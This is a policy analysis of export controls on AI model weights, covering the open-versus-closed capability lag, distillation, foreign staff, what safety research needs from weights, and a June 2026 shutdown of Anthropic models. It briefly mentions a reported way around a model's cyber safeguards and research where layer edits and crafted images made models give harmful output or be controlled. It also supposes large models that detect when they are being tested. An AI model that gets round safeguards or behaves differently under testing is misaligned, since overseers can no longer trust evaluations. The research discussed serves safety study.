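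The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, the gap is 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap has not obviously narrowed.

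The figure for any single model is much less certain than the average. Epoch scores Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, at 151.6 and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, at 153.5. But Kimi's score has a range of 148 to 159, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5, a leading closed model from the same week as Kimi.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to measure how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to reach that score. No open model had beaten Kimi's score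 by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Other well-known open models were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

These figures allow a rough check on the June letter to Anthropic. No closed model before Fable 5.1 had reached 337, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must score higher than Fable 5, which Commerce restricted on 12 June. If Commerce had kept the restriction, foreigners would have waited at most 145 days for a model of the same general ability. But Commerce was worried about hacking, and a model can match Fable 5 overall and still be worse at breaking into networks.

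Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open AI, used METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can handle has doubled roughly every 5.5 months, so the lag corresponds to a factor of

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

When the best closed model can do tasks that take a person twelve hours, the best open one can do tasks of about seven.

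The gap looks wider on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks some time after January 2025, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, possibly because developers train on public questions, deliberately or not, which inflates their models' scores. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A government that stole an unreleased model could therefore gain more than three or four months.

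The leading open models are Chinese. On 3 December the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 on the index Raschka used, which put it about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A licence requirement for American open weights would therefore have withheld a weaker model than the Chinese one anybody could download.

American controls on open weights could keep much more from rivals than they would now if China restricts its own releases. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. If China kept its best models at home, American open weights might become the best available abroad.

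### Theft and distillation

A licence requirement can restrain companies that obey the law but not thieves, so the safety of closed weights depends mostly on the developer's security. In 2025, BIS tried to improve that security by making it a condition of the licence exception in the Diffusion Rule.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research showing that a user can work out details of a closed model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns with its answers. Learning these details is far from copying the weights.

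Distillation transfers more. To improve its own model at programming, for example, a developer might collect a million solutions from another company's model and train on only those that pass a set of tests. (If it had the other model's weights, it could see how likely that model thought every possible next word was, instead of only the word it chose, and could learn more from each answer.)

Measurements of the gap cannot settle the dispute over how much of Chinese developers' progress has come from distillation. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same score, which is consistent with Moonshot having distilled Anthropic's models or having done its own work two months later.

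The companies that signed July's open letter rejected the charge that Kimi relied on stolen material. According to CEPA, they wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying rather than sweeping restrictions on distillation. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had suggested retaliating with export controls on Chinese open models. Such controls might deter other companies, but they would not stop anyone from distilling a model whose answers are still for sale.

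To prevent distillation, the government would have to restrict who can use hosted models, as it did in June. Even then, a company could open accounts under other names.

### What a government can still control after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Even after publication, the government can restrict other things that people need to use the weights or improve on them.

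Chips are the clearest example, though controls on them do little against a small group with a single server.

Developers of open models also withhold a lot. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who downloads the weights can run and adapt the model but may not be able to build its successor. BIS could control the technology and software that the developer withholds without changing either exclusion.

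### Foreign researchers at American laboratories

The figures on foreign staff count where people trained or were born, which is not the test export law applies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, cite a count by the research group MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They also report that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the laboratories' engineers out of their best models.

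The number of staff born abroad doesn't show how many the deemed-export rule covers, because the rule depends on a person's present status. If a laboratory has 1,000 technical staff, 700 of them born abroad, and 400 of those 700 have become US citizens or permanent residents, the rule applies to at most 300. The real number could be higher or lower, and neither published figure is enough to determine it.

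Losing 300 of 1,000 people would still be serious, and some of them would be safety researchers. But the government can avoid most of these losses by exempting foreign employees, or at least existing staff, as BIS did in its earlier rules on weights and transistors.

### What safety researchers need from weights

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, studied what researchers do with open models that they cannot do with closed ones. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 and found 258 that needed access to weights, which they compared with 137 papers that used closed models.

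Five of the eight identified ways of using a model were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, mostly needed the weights. The eighth was prompting, or giving a model inputs and reading its outputs. Researchers who used closed models did this almost exclusively.

About 27 per cent of the 258 papers examined a model's internals, as interpretability research does. Two teams did work they could not have done by sending questions to a chatbot. One changed individual layers of a model and found that even small edits could lead to harmful answers on subjects such as biotechnology. The other designed images that let an attacker control a model's output more than 80 per cent of the time.

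Miller and colleagues did not study safety research in particular, and they deliberately looked for papers that used weights, so their figures do not show what share of safety work would stop without weights. Their sample also suggests that requiring a licence for only the most capable weights would do limited damage, because it would have affected almost none of this work. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion weights, few enough to run on one chip or a small group of chips. Forty-nine of the papers used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

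Controls would hinder safety research on behaviors that smaller models don't show. If only the largest models can detect that they are being tested, a university group cannot learn how they do it by studying the internals of a small one.

Access to closed models doesn't currently fill this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to their internals as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Its only examples of deeper access involve the American and British government institutes, METR and the British nonprofit Apollo Research. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, an earlier interview study, found that insufficient access often limited research, though researchers' needs varied greatly between fields.

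A control on closed weights would therefore take little from most outside researchers, because they have never had those weights. It would mainly make it harder to give them more access, particularly as two of the groups with the deepest access are British. Charnock and colleagues favour structured access, in which an evaluator examines a model's internals through an interface without receiving the weights. This would suit foreign evaluators well if using a hosted model does not count as an export, but the June letter put that in doubt.

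### Eighteen days in June

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it cut off American customers as well as foreign ones. Some of those customers were security teams looking for flaws in their own software. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview found them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects.

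Those projects had patched only 97 of the flaws. Krikorian himself says that people who can sort and fix bugs are scarcer than ways to find them. With about 1,500 known flaws already in need of repair, losing access to the newest models for 18 days probably delayed few fixes, except where teams also used the models to write them.

On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. The group asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. The signatories accepted that AI had made it much easier to find flaws and write programs to exploit them. According to Krikorian, they objected that the order disarmed defenders without removing the risk, because similar models were available elsewhere. Nearly 150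 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

Some evidence suggests that similar models were available. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which was better, and the test used Mythos Preview, while Commerce had restricted the newer Mythos 5. A security researcher who had reviewed the reported way around the safeguards, quoted by the R Street Institute, said the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". If she is right, it would be hard to block attackers' questions without also blocking defenders'.

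Foreign developers quickly used the shutdown in their advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese lab Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the letter. This is plausible for the marketing, but large models take a long time to train, so at least the Chinese model would probably have been released anyway. Many customers had also switched before June. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

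The shutdown shows that a restriction on foreign users can become a restriction on everyone within hours. It was too short to show how much safety research a lasting restriction would prevent, or whether customers left for good. Finding out about customers would take at least a year of contract renewals. Nobody can tell whether the shutdown stopped an attack. The episode is also poor evidence about controls on publication, because Anthropic never intended to publish these weights.

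According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), the administration lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. The article concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. But a supporter could say that the restriction worked, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards.

### What a few months' delay is worth

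Even critics concede that controls can buy time. Krikorian says so about the June order. An article in Just Security doubts that export controls can decide who leads in AI, but says they may make it harder for a rival to reach the frontier.

A short delay can matter a lot in cybersecurity. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive the update containing it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which Z.ai's GLM 5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. If a model like that had arrived three months later, Mozilla would have had three more months to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

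The value of a delay depends on how long defenders need to prepare. If open models match a closed model's dangerous ability after four months and defenders need six, they are exposed for two months. A control that holds back open models for two more months removes that exposure. If defenders need three years, as Amodei fears they might against a biological weapon, the same control only cuts the exposure from 32 months to 30, though even that could save many lives.

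Supporters of controls can also point out that open-weight releases are irreversible, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Wrongly allowing a release is therefore a more serious mistake than wrongly blocking one, which a government can later correct. This is a strong argument for testing a model before anyone posts its weights, but a weaker one for a long ban, because waiting helps only while people use the time to learn or prepare and nobody else releases a similar model. At present, however long Congress kept a control on American open weights, it would delay foreign attackers only until the next comparable Chinese release.

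*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the wide spread of open models as inevitable. It recommends testing what a model can do after someone retrains it to cause harm, and developing models that resist such retraining. If that research succeeds, it would reduce the danger from a release instead of postponing it. Researchers need access to the weights for this work.

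### Weights, papers and test results compared

The likely benefits and costs of a control differ a great deal between these products of AI research:

| What the control covers | What rivals or attackers would lose | What safety research would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | A lead of several months, if security is good | Little, if foreign staff and vetted evaluators are exempt |
| Weights meant for publication | Little while Chinese open models are better | Outsiders' direct study of the newest models |
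| Interpretability papers | Some modest improvements to training | Most outside checking of results |
| Hazardous test outputs | Instructions that someone could follow at once | Little, if scores and general methods stay public |

The benefit of controlling closed weights is smaller than the table suggests, because companies already have strong commercial reasons not to give those weights away. A licence requirement would mainly affect companies when they want to share weights, such as with a foreign office, a foreign customer's data centre or an evaluator abroad. A foreign data centre seems the most likely of these to cause a leak, and an evaluator's work seems the most useful for safety, so it would make sense to treat the two differently.

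Whether it is worth controlling weights meant for publication depends on the model. Controlling a model weaker than Kimi would hinder researchers without keeping anything from rivals. An American open model would be a much better candidate for at least a temporary hold if it were clearly better than any other and tests had shown that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Interpretability papers are the worst candidates for controls. A rival that wants the modest gains these papers have produced can experiment on the open models it already has, and officials would have to read a great many harmless papers to find the few that mattered.

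Hazardous test outputs are the best candidates for control, because there are few of them and other researchers can usually do without the details. But a transcript in which a closed model explains a dangerous procedure is worth protecting only until an open model will give the same explanation, and open models have recently trailed closed ones by about three or four months in general ability.
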